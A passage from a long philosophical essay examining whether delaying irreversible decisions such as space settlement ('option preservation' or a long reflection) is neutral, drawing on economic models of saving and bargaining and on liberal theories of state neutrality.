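Stocker objects that people might have to take some decisions before the long reflection that is supposed to examine them. MacAskill wants humanity to reduce extinction risks almost to zero before the reflection starts. Stocker doubts that anyone could remove the danger of nuclear war without a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection should consider. The same problem arises if people first make themselves more intelligent, or extend their lives so that they can see the reflection through. Temporary institutions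 would reduce this problem, but only if people could dissolve them in practice afterwards.

Selfish incentives also make the wait unstable. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain more from doing so than it would lose by ending the reflection early. If everyone knows this, each group expects another to leave first and so has less reason to wait. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep 500 generations from acting in their own interest.

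Stocker thinks the best reply is that a long reflection might not take long. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10^36 mental computations in total, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second, enough to match the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build the computer first, and they might make irreversible mistakes in the meantime. He also doubts that moral philosophy is the kind of problem that more computation solves.

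### Would people think better during a long pause?

Some critics fear that the long reflection would become a great stagnation, in which people had more time to think but got worse at thinking. False beliefs lead to failure in war, trade and engineering. A company that misunderstands its customers loses money, and a bridge built on wrong calculations falls down. Without the threat of such failures, ideas could spread because they were fun to believe, made their supporters look good or stigmatised those who disagreed. If the economy also stopped growing, people could become richer only at others' expense, which would give them a stronger motive to use moral arguments as weapons in fights over resources.

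MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* proposes one practical way to test moral ideas: let people move fairly freely between societies and see where they go. But the book also suggests that international rules might need to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. If the most attractive countries had to close their borders, the test would stop working. A society might also seem attractive because it lived off the work of others.

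Stocker suggests that great works may owe their strengths as well as their weaknesses to the pressures of their time, whereas MacAskill seems to assume that Aristotle would have been a better philosopher if he had not lived in a slave society. Thinkers in the long reflection would also belong to a particular society, and they might defend whatever it depended on. If that society had reached safety by creating and deleting trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those systems did not matter. People in a safe world might also care less about ethics, since many people become dedicated altruists in response to an urgent problem.

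The critics' fears about growth apply mainly to very long waits. Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the reflection, and MacAskill does not clearly call for an end to growth. If people postponed only the settlement of other stars, the economy could still grow by 2 per cent a year. After fifty years it would be about 2.7 times as large. After 500 years it would be about 20,000 times as large, and the resources of one solar system might have begun to limit it. The critics would prefer people to reflect while they go on growing and settling space. That would preserve the pressures that keep people's thinking sound, but the first settlers might fix the rules for everyone else before the reflection reached any conclusions.

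### Longtermists who would not simply wait

In the timing models, people who are patient and count future generations usually wait longest. But some longtermists worry mainly about futures with extreme suffering on a vast scale. Lukas Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Gloor objects to telling people with such views that they should just prevent extinction and leave the moral questions to our descendants.

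Like Winston, he thinks that keeping options open helps least when the wrong people are in control. He also suspects that we are better placed to reduce the most pressing risks of extreme suffering now than later, partly because by then it may be too late.

His objection is stronger against relying on survival alone than against option preservation, which also tries to stop anyone from permanently deciding the future. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes another passage that gives a reason to delay space settlement. If people spread out among the stars before reflecting together, the distances could make it much harder for them to cooperate in preventing suffering. People who fear extreme suffering may therefore support delaying settlement while doubting that they can leave everything else to later generations.

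MacAskill and Assadi think longtermists should do more than protect humanity's survival and wait. They reject Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. They argue that this principle makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce one in between. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises their alternative view that people can also improve the long-term future by influencing what gets locked in, and when or whether lock-in happens.

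They divide the expected gain from an action into two parts:

gain = (P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for wasting the time or money instead. The first part measures the action's effect on the risk of catastrophe, and the second measures its effect on how good the future will be if we avoid one.

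In one example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If that value is otherwise 100 and there are no other risks, the government adds 1 through greater safety and subtracts 5 through a worse future, yet Maxipok still recommends it.

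MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They recommend both postponing it and improving whatever does get locked in, for instance by spreading power more widely over the institutions that govern AGI and by putting humble, morally motivated people in charge of designing them. These recommendations can conflict. Suppose a decent constitution available now would achieve 70 per cent of the best possible value. Waiting fifty years would produce a perfect one, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone else will impose a constitution that achieves only 20 per cent. The chance of getting through all fifty years is then about 61 per cent, and waiting would achieve about 68 per cent of the best possible value on average, so adopting the decent constitution now is better. If the yearly risk were half as large, waiting would achieve about 82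 per cent and would be the better choice.

These numbers are invented, and they depend on everyone agreeing about what the constitutions are worth. In practice, the people who controlled the superintelligence would probably give their own constitution a high score. MacAskill and Assadi want to increase the influence of moral views that are more likely to lead to the very best outcomes. This may be good advice, but following it requires deciding which views those are, which loses much of the apparent neutrality of simply waiting.

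Other longtermists doubt that the change of emphasis matters so much. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* guesses that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. If so, those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* raises a more basic objection, that hardly anything we do now seems likely to have predictable effects in trillions of years, so preventing extinction remains the clearest goal. This objection is stronger against trying to improve a lock-in than against postponing one, because people can delay a constitution without knowing which constitution would be best.

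## Which values gain influence while decisions wait?

Suppose people postpone the settlement programme for a century and then write its constitution. Wealth and power will have changed hands in the meantime. If people with certain values tend to get richer during the wait, or negotiate better terms after it, their values will count for more in the constitution. This could happen even if those people had opposed the delay, and even if nobody's values had got better or worse.

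Economic models of saving and of bargaining both suggest that patient people would gain influence. These models are not about option preservation, so applying them to it is an inference, which holds only under conditions that may well fail.

### The thrifty and the improvident

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He considered it "ethically indefensible" to care less about enjoyments because they come later, but at the end of the paper he worked out what would happen if families did so at different rates. In modern notation, a family's spending changes each year by

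growth of spending = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the interest rate and η again measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. A family whose ρ is below r saves, and can spend more every year. A family whose ρ is above r spends its savings and then borrows, until it can barely live on what remains after paying interest. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the point at which more income would add nothing.

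Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this conjecture. In his model households last for ever, which amounts to parents caring about their heirs as they do about themselves. Each household has a constant ρ, all of them earn the same return, and nobody can borrow against future wages. In the long run the household with the lowest ρ owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages. The most patient household keeps saving until the return on capital has fallen to its own ρ. At that return saving isn't worthwhile for anyone less patient, so the others gradually use up their capital. Even a slightly less patient household ends up with none, though it takes longer.

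How long would this take? Suppose that two groups both earn 5 per cent a year. The patient group starts with 10 per cent of all wealth and reinvests everything it earns. The other group spends 3 points of its return each year, so its wealth grows by only 2 per cent. After t years the patient group's share is

0.1·1.05^t / (0.1·1.05^t + 0.9·1.02^t)

The patient group's share of the two groups' combined wealth rises to 17 per cent after 20 years, 32 per cent after 50 and about 67 per cent after 100. It becomes the richer group after 76 years. A twenty-year ban on claiming resources in space would therefore shift wealth modestly towards the patient group, while a period of reflection lasting several centuries would leave the other group with almost none of the wealth.

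Ramsey also described a case in which wealth does not concentrate like this. If people care nothing for their heirs, the patient ones save while young and spend everything before they die. Each generation starts from nothing, so no class takes over. For wealth to concentrate, patient saving has to be carried on by something that outlives the individual savers, such as a family, a church, a foundation or a state.

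### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell has studied people who might use this effect on purpose. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he considers donors who can fund projects now or invest the money to fund projects later. A patient donor has to take into account less patient donors who will spend in the meantime.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who want to support the same thing, such as scientific research, and differ only in their ρ. In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. Even a slight difference in ρ produces this complete division.

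For example, suppose both funders earn 5 per cent, ρ is 1 per cent for the patient funder and 3 per cent for the other, and η is 1. If the patient funder starts with a tenth of the money, Trammell's formulas imply that it spends nothing for 90 years, while its money grows about ninety-fold, and that from then on it alone decides what to support.

The impatient funder has an advantage too, because it moves first. It knows that the patient funder will pay later, so it can spend its money faster than it otherwise would. If both had to commit to a spending schedule at the start, the patient funder would not have to start paying until year 111. By spending early, the impatient funder gets the patient funder to start about 21 years sooner.

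Other people may interfere with a patient fund's growth. American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Trammell shows that such a minimum can be nearly as bad for a small patient funder as losing everything, since it forces the funder to spend while others are already spending heavily. In 2021 two US senators proposed payout rules for donor-advised funds, the accounts in which donors set money aside for later giving. Trammell also mentions that in 1961 the US government opposed trusts meant to collect interest for 500 years. Some feared that the trusts would eventually "amount to all the total value of the world". Compound interest gave this fear some basis, since a dollar that earns 5 per cent a year for 500 years becomes about $39 billion.

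Patient giving faces other objections. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to* raises the possibility that humanity destroys itself before the fund spends anything, or that everyone becomes so rich that the gift is useless. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that a donor could give $10 billion to poor people today and they could invest it in an index fund themselves. This is a good objection to the claim that waiting helps the poor more. But the recipients would then decide how to use the money a century later, so a donor who wants future influence would lose it by giving now.

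### Who can afford to hold out?

Patient people may also do better once the talks about the constitution begin. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, considered two people who have to agree on how to divide a pie. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal in the next round. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of a slice by δ1 for the person who proposes first and by δ2 for the other.

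Let x be the share she keeps whenever she proposes, and y the share he keeps whenever he does. She has to offer him just as much as he could get by waiting one round, so 1 − x = δ2·y. For the same reason he has to offer her 1 − y = δ1·x. Putting the two equations together gives

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1·δ2)

If she is more patient, with a δ1 of 0.95 against his δ2 of 0.80, she gets 83 per cent of the pie when she proposes first and 79 per cent when he does. If both had a discount factor of 0.95, they would split the pie almost evenly, with 51 per cent for whoever proposed first. In each case they agree in the first round, so the patient side benefits from being able to wait without having to do so.

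When the rounds are very short, it hardly matters who goes first, and the more patient side's share approaches ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2), where ρ1 is its rate and ρ2 is the other side's. At the yearly rates Stern and Nordhaus used in their climate work, 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, the more patient side would get about 94 per cent.

These discount factors measure how much each side loses from delay, which depends on more than pure time preference. Suppose two women have no time preference, but one has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year and the other a 1 per cent chance. If neither gains anything from an agreement she doesn't live to see, and the rounds are short, the healthier woman gets about 91 per cent of the pie. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who each lose a fixed amount per round. If the first proposer loses even slightly less than the other, she gets the whole pie. So the advantage may go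 to the young, the healthy and the rich, whatever their values.

In Rubinstein's model nobody gets any of the pie until there is a deal, whereas under the settlement programme ordinary life would go on while people argued about the constitution. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the two sides receive payoffs while they disagree, and these depend on what each side does. If both are patient enough, there can be many possible outcomes instead of one, including long delays that leave both worse off. Being more patient than the other side then no longer guarantees a larger share.

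Real people also refuse offers they find insulting. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that fairness and learning, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. The players' behaviour fitted a model with a bias against accepting unequal splits. A religious movement might well refuse 17 per cent of the influence over humanity's future, although the formula implies that it should accept.

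### From wealth to values

The models are about money and pies. Patient people's values gain influence only if their property is secure, their values survive along with it, and wealth counts when people make the decision.

Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would sweep savings away. He called wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected, because they destroy the principal as well as the interest. But a war that destroyed the same fraction of everyone's wealth would leave each group's share unchanged. The danger to the patient group is confiscation aimed at large fortunes that seem idle. If the yearly chance of confiscation were 1 per cent, the group's fortune would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

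Ramsey also assumed that later generations would have the same motives, and so would not selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. This is hard to believe over long periods. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruists, whose movement is influenced by longtermism. Of the 377 people who answered the question, only 44 per cent reported a pure time preference of zero, and 10 per cent reported at least 5 per cent a year. Governments can change faster than families. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2017, and Trammell observes that the new president was also having officials adopt less patient rules for discounting.

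The table shows how these changes affect the worked example. The basic example corresponds to an η of 1, with a ρ of almost zero for the patient group and 3 per cent for the other. If η is 2, extra money matters less to people who expect to be rich, so even the patient group spends 2.5 percentage points of its return each year, and the other group spends 4.

| Change to the example | Patient share after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
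|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 32% | 67% |
| η is 2 instead of 1 | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Every 25 years, a fifth of the patient group's wealth goes to heirs who spend like the other group | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| Every 25 years, half of it does | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| A law makes the patient group pay out its whole return | 7% | 4% | 2% |

If half of the patient group's wealth goes to spendthrift heirs in each generation, the group will have a smaller share after a century of saving than it started with.

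The example also ignores wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) recall Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality grows from generation to generation until large wars or heirs who squander their fortunes reset it. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because as the rich saved, there were too few workers to use the extra capital, so the return on capital fell and wages rose. If machines could do all the work, capital would no longer need workers. In that case, they expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to end up with all the galaxies.

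This forecast depends on how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who really pays a tax on capital (Economic Forces, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026). But if it is even roughly right, Becker's result becomes more relevant to the settlement programme, because less patient people would no longer have wages to live on.

Dividing the universe into equal shares at the start, which MacAskill has considered, would not prevent patient people from gaining influence if people could trade their shares. Someone who discounts at 3 per cent a year values a benefit 500 years away at less than a millionth of the same benefit today. She would willingly sell a distant galaxy to someone more patient in exchange for a better house, though her grandchildren might regret the sale.

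Saving can increase a group's share of wealth without increasing its share of votes. If everyone alive voted on the constitution, a group that owned 67 per cent of the wealth but made up 10 per cent of the electorate would have 10 per cent of the votes. Money can still buy campaigns, newspapers and expert advice, though, and the owners of the machines might refuse to build what the voters had chosen. Competition between countries could also matter more than votes within them. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies once AI does most of the work. An autocracy that made its people consume less and invest more would be a patient saver in Becker's sense, whatever its rulers wanted the wealth for.

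People who spend little accumulate more wealth, whatever their reasons. In an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel raised the case of humans or AIs that value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Such a miser's wealth would grow faster than that of a longtermist who occasionally funded a vaccine. So a long wait could increase the influence of patience without increasing the influence of concern for future people.

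### What could reverse the effect

High birth rates among present-focused groups would reduce the savers' political influence wherever people vote. Suppose that the two groups in the example start with the same shares of votes as of wealth. If the larger, present-focused group grows by 1 per cent a year and the patient group stays the same size, after a century the patient group will have 67 per cent of the wealth but only about 4 per cent of the votes. The majority could then tax that wealth away. Hanson's forecast that communities like the Amish will replace today's dominant culture also relies on birth rates, although groups with large families need not be present-focused.

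A seizure of power by the impatient side would reverse the effect much faster. In Rubinstein's model, neither side can take the pie without the other's agreement. If the impatient side had a good chance of starting the settlement programme alone, it would have no reason to accept the 17 or 21 per cent that the formula leaves it. It would also have a reason to act early, because its position weakens every year the patient group keeps saving. Patient people might move first as well, since they care more about who controls the distant future.

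Option preservation is supposed to stop anyone from settling the future by force. An authority that achieved this and kept the peace for a century would also protect the fortunes of patient savers. This would strengthen the savers' position unless the authority redistributed wealth or gave wealth little weight in the final decision.

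## Is a policy with unequal effects still neutral?

Option preservation suits some people better than others, depending on how patient they are, whose interests they count and what they expect of later generations. A long wait may also shift wealth towards the patient. Supporters can accept this and still call the aim neutral, because almost every law helps some people's plans more than others'. A law that closes shops on Sundays to give staff a day off suits Christians better than Jews or Muslims, but its purpose need not be religious.

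Political philosophers have long argued about what it means for a state to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Option preservation is neutral under some of their definitions but not others.

### Reasons and effects

A policy has neutrality of justification if the reasons given for it do not assume that one view of the good is better than others. It has neutrality of effect if it leaves every view of the good equally well placed.

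Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, and later in *Political Liberalism*, defended neutrality of aim, which is related to the first idea. It requires that a state not design its basic institutions and policies to favour any particular religious, philosophical or moral outlook. He gave up on neutrality of effect. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, says Rawls's reason was that some outlooks will flourish and others fail under any state, partly because of what that state is like.

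In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) argued that liberal theory limits the reasons a state may act on but doesn't promise every way of life the same success. He was answering critics who thought the liberal state was biased towards individualistic ways of life, and who he believed had misread the theory. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) draws on Kymlicka to show that even basic freedoms have unequal effects, because boring and unpopular ways of life lose members when people are free to leave.

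Option preservation clearly isn't neutral in its effects, but neither is starting the settlement programme or freedom of religion. Almost no policy is neutral in this sense, so this is a weak criticism of option preservation.

Whether the policy is neutral in aim depends on who adopts it and why. A government that delays the programme because nobody knows which constitution is best has a neutral aim. If it passed the same law because longtermists will probably be richer and more influential in a century, its aim would not be neutral.

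*Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry 2011) gives a usable test for neutrality of justification. An argument passes if its reasons are still good enough without any support from controversial claims about what gives life value, ultimate human nature or our place in reality.

A short delay can pass this test. In the earlier example, where launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, every view in the comparison would wait at least four years. The case for those four years therefore works whatever people think about time preference or future generations. The patient longtermist wants another 34 years, and her case for them collapses without her view that future people count. (If safety work reduced the risk by only 1 per cent a year, some views would launch at once, and no delay would pass.)

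It would be odd to exempt discount rates from Lowry's test on the grounds that they are not claims about what gives life value. Whether people who may never exist have any claim on us is about as controversial as most religious questions.

Patten thinks neutral reasons are too easy to find, and notes that Joseph Raz makes a related criticism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Legislators with no idea which religion is true might establish the majority's church because this will make more citizens respect the state. Their reason involves no judgement about religion, yet most people would say they had favoured one. A government might likewise impose a fifty-year wait purely to keep the peace between rival powers. Its reasons would be neutral, but the wait would still favour patient people over impatient ones.

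A policy can also be neutral even when the reasons for it are not. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes a similar reading of John Stuart Mill by Charles Larmore, in which Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but his justification for them is not, because it relies on the controversial value of individuality.

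Much the same is true of option preservation when longtermists defend it. They don't choose between final destinations for humanity, but they favour waiting partly because they think the far future matters enormously.

Rudisill doesn't think this sort of justification is a defect. He imagines strict Calvinists who believe that everyone's good lies in obedience to God, and who would do badly under either Mill's liberalism or Rawls's. Mill's state would tell them they are wrong about the good life, so it would at least have to consider their arguments. Rawls's state would treat their arguments as irrelevant, since it doesn't claim they are mistaken. Similarly, a dying man can dispute a longtermist's claim that the interests of future people outweigh his, but he has less to argue with if she tells him only that the delay is neutral.

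Raz thought that the state may favour worthwhile ways of life, partly because people need an adequate range of valuable options to be autonomous. Patten replies that complex liberal societies normally have thousands of options already. He quotes a later essay in which Raz seems to agree, though Raz adds that many societies bar some groups from these options. If the same is true of humanity's possible futures, autonomy doesn't require keeping as many open as possible. A smaller number of good ones would be enough if people could really choose them, but somebody would have to judge which were good.

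### The same rule for everyone

Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires a state's policies to accommodate rival views of the good equally. Whether they do depends on what the state gives each view, not on how well each one does afterwards. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money has treated them equally, even if one succeeds and the other fails.

In Patten's main example, a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents like softball and only a handful like cricket, so the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. Patten thinks the town has still treated both sports equally. In his view, people are responsible for their own aims, and those whose aims are unpopular or expensive have no complaint if they get the same treatment as everyone else.

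A fifty-year wait can look neutral in the same way as the open field, because it bars everyone from starting a permanent programme. Someone with a ρ of 3 per cent values the postponed benefits at less than a quarter of what they would be worth to her today, but she might have to accept this as a consequence of her impatience, as the cricketers have to accept the consequences of liking cricket.

The comparison makes the policy look more neutral than it is, because some aims need irreversible steps more than others do. Suppose the town lets any group use the field as long as it builds nothing permanent. Picnickers lose nothing, but a congregation that wants a church can't build one there. The rule could be unfair even though it doesn't mention religion. A special tax on lacrosse doesn't mention any person either, but Patten considers it unfair because it burdens one activity that has no essential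 connection with justice.

A ban on irreversible steps has that connection when it stops a tyrant from seizing control of the future. Another thirty years of debate after that danger has passed seems more like a discretionary public good, which some people want and others don't. For discretionary goods, Patten borrows Rawls's principle that people should contribute in proportion to what they receive. People who die during the wait bear a heavy burden and receive very little.

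Old age is not a taste either. In Bostrom's timing formula, a higher death rate and greater impatience reduce the value of a future launch in the same way, but they are very different morally. We can perhaps ask a woman to take responsibility for being impatient, but not for being 85. Patten's argument is therefore a much better answer to the charge about delay than to the charge about who bears the losses.

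Part of the objection about who bears the burden doesn't depend on people's views of the good. Young and old people with the same values can want different launch dates, so a policy could be fully neutral between values and still be unfair to the old.

Supporters might hope that people would become more patient during a long period of reflection, so that the burden would disappear. Patten responds to a similar hope about policies that try to improve people's tastes. He argues that preferences are hard to change, and that people who keep their old ones still bear the burden. Their way of life may also get harder to pursue as others abandon it. The people in the greatest hurry would also have the least time to be persuaded during a long wait.

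Patten limits neutrality in two ways that make option preservation easier to defend. First, the state owes no neutrality to views that are hostile to other people's self-determination, so a man who wants to rule everyone for ever can't complain that a ban on lock-in is biased against him. This limit doesn't apply to a woman who only wants a cure, so she can still make that complaint. Second, neutrality is one consideration among several, and a strong enough reason can override it. A serious risk of human extinction would surely be strong enough, though the prospect of a slightly better constitution might not be.

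### Goods that help whatever people want

One could also defend option preservation by arguing that open options are useful to everyone. Rawls argued this way about what he called primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity and income. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles of justice in an "original position", where nobody knows their own talents, religion or plans. They can't favour their own way of life, so they try to get as many primary goods as possible, because these help with almost any plan.

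Thomas Nagel objected in a 1973 review that this was less neutral than it looked, because primary goods are more useful for some plans than for others. In a passage that Patten quotes, Nagel says the original position assumes an individualistic ideal in which the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path". A man who wants above all to live in a devout community gets less out of private income and free choice than an entrepreneur does. If he doesn't know he is devout, he may agree to principles that suit the entrepreneur.

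Adina Schwartz made a related argument in the same year. If everyone in the original position prefers more wealth to less, they will design a society around that preference. A woman who then discovered that she was a socialist might find such a society unacceptable.

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) and later work that any principles of justice will encourage some ways of life and discourage others, and that no society has room for all of them. His example is a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals. It would die out in a just society, but that would not show that the society had treated its believers unjustly. He later added that his list of primary goods describes what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than what everybody happens to want.

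He did accept that a bias could be unjust, for example if only individualistic ways of life could last in a liberal society, or if they dominated so completely that religious and communal groups could not flourish.

In Forethought's *Viatopia*, MacAskill extends the idea of primary goods from people to societies. His "societal primary goods" include material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

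He lists optionality separately from them, among the conditions that help a society steer towards the best futures and away from dystopias. So he isn't claiming that open options serve every possible aim. His case for keeping options open assumes that some futures are better than others and that a society can improve at finding the better ones.

Even the first list has a problem that Rawls's list mostly avoids. A person's income serves her own plan, but a society's members have conflicting plans, so a good that helps the society pursue any aim may not help every member pursue hers. Suppose most people want to fill other planets with cities and a minority wants to leave those planets wild. Better rockets help this society do what it wants but make things worse by the minority's standards. Scientific knowledge can have the same effect.

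Nagel's objection applies more strongly to optionality than to health or knowledge. A healthy person can use her health today, while a society that wants to keep an option open has to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. People can also decline most primary goods, but nobody can opt out of a worldwide delay. A monk can give away his income, for example, and someone who distrusts medicine can avoid doctors.

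Some ideals also require permanence. A religious group may want to dedicate a planet to God for ever, and conservationists may want to protect one permanently. Keeping options open for ever would prevent both. One reader of *Viatopia*, commenting in Forethought's newsletter, suggested that society should never give a final answer on how to live. That would amount to permanently refusing people with ideals like these.

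Health is open to objection too, since someone who thinks lives should end at a natural age may not want superintelligent medicine, though she can refuse it. A low risk of catastrophe is probably the hardest item to object to, because nearly every plan requires the world to survive. Much of the appeal of option preservation comes from that item. People who support it because they fear extinction may be endorsing safety rather than keeping many futures open.

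Rawls's reply partly supports option preservation. A twenty-year ban on claiming resources in space isn't unjust merely because it frustrates would-be settlers, since every arrangement frustrates somebody. A 10,000-year wait is harder to defend this way, because by the end only patient and deliberative outlooks might still have influence, and that resembles the kind of bias Rawls admitted would be unjust. His reply also concerns whether ways of life survive over generations, so it does little to answer a woman who objects that she herself will die before the wait ends.

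### Is acting now any more neutral?

Supporters of delay can answer that starting the settlement programme now also takes sides, because it favours people who are impatient or close to death and, most of all, whoever writes the constitution. That is true, but it doesn't make either choice neutral. Patten observes that standing by while a bully beats up a weaker person is a strange way of not taking sides, so delay isn't neutral just because it involves doing less.

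Whom a delay helps or harms also depends on what we compare it with. Patten defines neutrality of effects relative to "an appropriate baseline" but doesn't say which baseline is appropriate. The table applies Bostrom's and Binder's models to the earlier example, with no time preference, a life after launch that is longer but no better, and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year.

| | Launch now | Wait fifty years | Never launch |
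|---|---|---|---|
| Expected remaining life of the average living person | 700 years | 429 years | 40 years |
| Humanity's chance of reaching a vast future | 50% | 95% | 0% |

Compared with launching now, a fifty-year wait gives the average living person 271 fewer expected years but raises humanity's chance by 45 percentage points. Critics object to this unequal effect. Compared with never launching, the same wait gives the average living person an extra 389 years, and future people gain too.

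A supporter of delay may prefer the second comparison, arguing that nobody is entitled to cures that don't exist yet. An opponent will say that in the settlement programme the cures are ready and somebody is withholding them.

We might instead compare the wait with what would happen if nobody enforced any policy. That would probably be a race between companies or governments. Nobody knows when it would end or how dangerous it would be, and it's hard to see why its result should be the standard of fairness.

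A better argument for delay is that starting the programme is irreversible, whereas a society that waits can still start it next year. Waiting has unequal effects, but it seems less partisan because it lets the impatient side try again, a chance the patient side would not have once the programme started.

But the people who die during the wait can't try again. For a man with a year to live, a fifty-year delay is as irreversible as the constitution. The argument treats humanity as a single owner of the option, who will still be able to use it in fifty years. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that *Viatopia* uses "we" ambiguously. This matters here because, on the person-affecting view, the owners are the individuals now alive, and each has the option only while she lives.

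This doesn't remove the asymmetry. A failed launch also takes away everyone's options, and a young woman who hated the constitution might have to live under it for 1,400 years. If about 1 per cent of the people alive today died each year, about 82 per cent of them would still be alive after a twenty-year wait and could benefit from having kept the choice open. None would be alive after 10,000 years, unless medicine had improved enormously without the programme. So the asymmetry is a good reason for short delays even on the person-affecting view, but it becomes a weaker reason as the delay gets longer.

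No neutral baseline seems to be left. Rawls thought that only a theory of justice could determine how much room a society should leave for different ways of life. Patten concedes that his account depends on the view that justice means giving people fair shares of resources rather than equal success. A baseline for option preservation would likewise have to come from a theory of what we owe to people alive today and to people who may live later. Such a theory might be correct, but the two sides disagree about what we owe to these people.

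### Waiting because we might be wrong

One defence of keeping options open, based on moral uncertainty, seems to avoid choosing between moral views. People disagree about what is good, and any of them could be mistaken, so everyone has a reason to put off permanent decisions.

Rudisill lists three grounds for treating conflicting judgements as legitimate: more than one of them may be right, there may be no right answer, or the matter may be too uncertain to settle. Only the last gives much reason to wait. If several ways of life are equally good, people could make room for them all now, and if there is no right answer, waiting will not reveal one. Even uncertainty justifies waiting only if waiting is likely to reduce it or to leave the decision to people better able to make it.

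MacAskill's call for humility in *Viatopia* relies on the assumption that we should expect moral progress. He predicts that any utopia designed today would appal "our more-enlightened descendants". Anyone who rejects that assumption will accept the humility but question whether our descendants will be more enlightened, because doubting our own judgement doesn't give us a reason to trust theirs.

The two-period model gives a rough idea of how much trust the argument needs. Suppose that a woman is unsure whether to be patient, with a δ of 0.95, or impatient, with a δ of 0.30. She is also unsure whether later choosers will mostly correct mistakes, which makes their decision worth 25 on balance, or mostly overturn good choices, which makes it worth −25. Waiting costs 10, as before. If her two doubts are independent, she should wait only if

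E[δ] × 25 × (2c − 1) > 10

where E[δ] is the average discount factor, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be right, and c is her confidence that later choosers will improve things.

| Probability she gives to the patient view | Confidence in later choosers needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 25% | 93% |
| 10% | No level is enough |

In this invented example, she can be completely open-minded and still have no reason to wait. If she is evenly divided on both questions, later choosers' decision is worth nothing to her on average, so she loses 10 by waiting for it. To have a reason to wait, she needs a fairly definite opinion about later generations, and the less sure she is about patience, the more confident she has to be in them.

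It is also hard to weigh moral views that disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of the person-affecting view and gives the impersonal view 1 per cent. On the impersonal view, a vast future would contain a million lives for every person alive today, each worth as much as a 1,400-year life. Waiting fifty years raises the chance of that future by 45 percentage points, so even after weighting by 1 per cent, the expected gain is 4,500 such lives per living person. The 271 years lost on the person-affecting view equal about a fifth of one such life.

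If she multiplies each view's stakes by its probability and adds the results, the view she almost entirely rejects will determine her decision. This procedure doesn't assume that longtermism is true, but it favours longtermism because longtermists claim that more is at stake. In a moral parliament of the kind Bostrom mentioned, she would instead give each view votes in proportion to its probability. The impersonal view would then have one vote in a hundred, and its delegates could win a long delay only by bargaining with the others.

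## How much of the bias can be removed?

Supporters of option preservation can reply that keeping options open does not require making people wait for everything. The settlement programme ties its cures, wealth and energy to a permanent constitution and permanent claims on other worlds, but a real policy could provide these benefits without the permanent commitments. Neither a cancer drug nor a monthly payment to every household closes off an important future, and a later government could raise, cut or stop the payment.

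This reply fits MacAskill's priorities. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, they include preventing autocracy, governing deep space and developing a regime of rights for AI systems, none of which obviously requires anyone to hold back a medicine. But he acknowledges in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that some of his proposals might not be good from a short-term perspective.

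### Taking the programme apart

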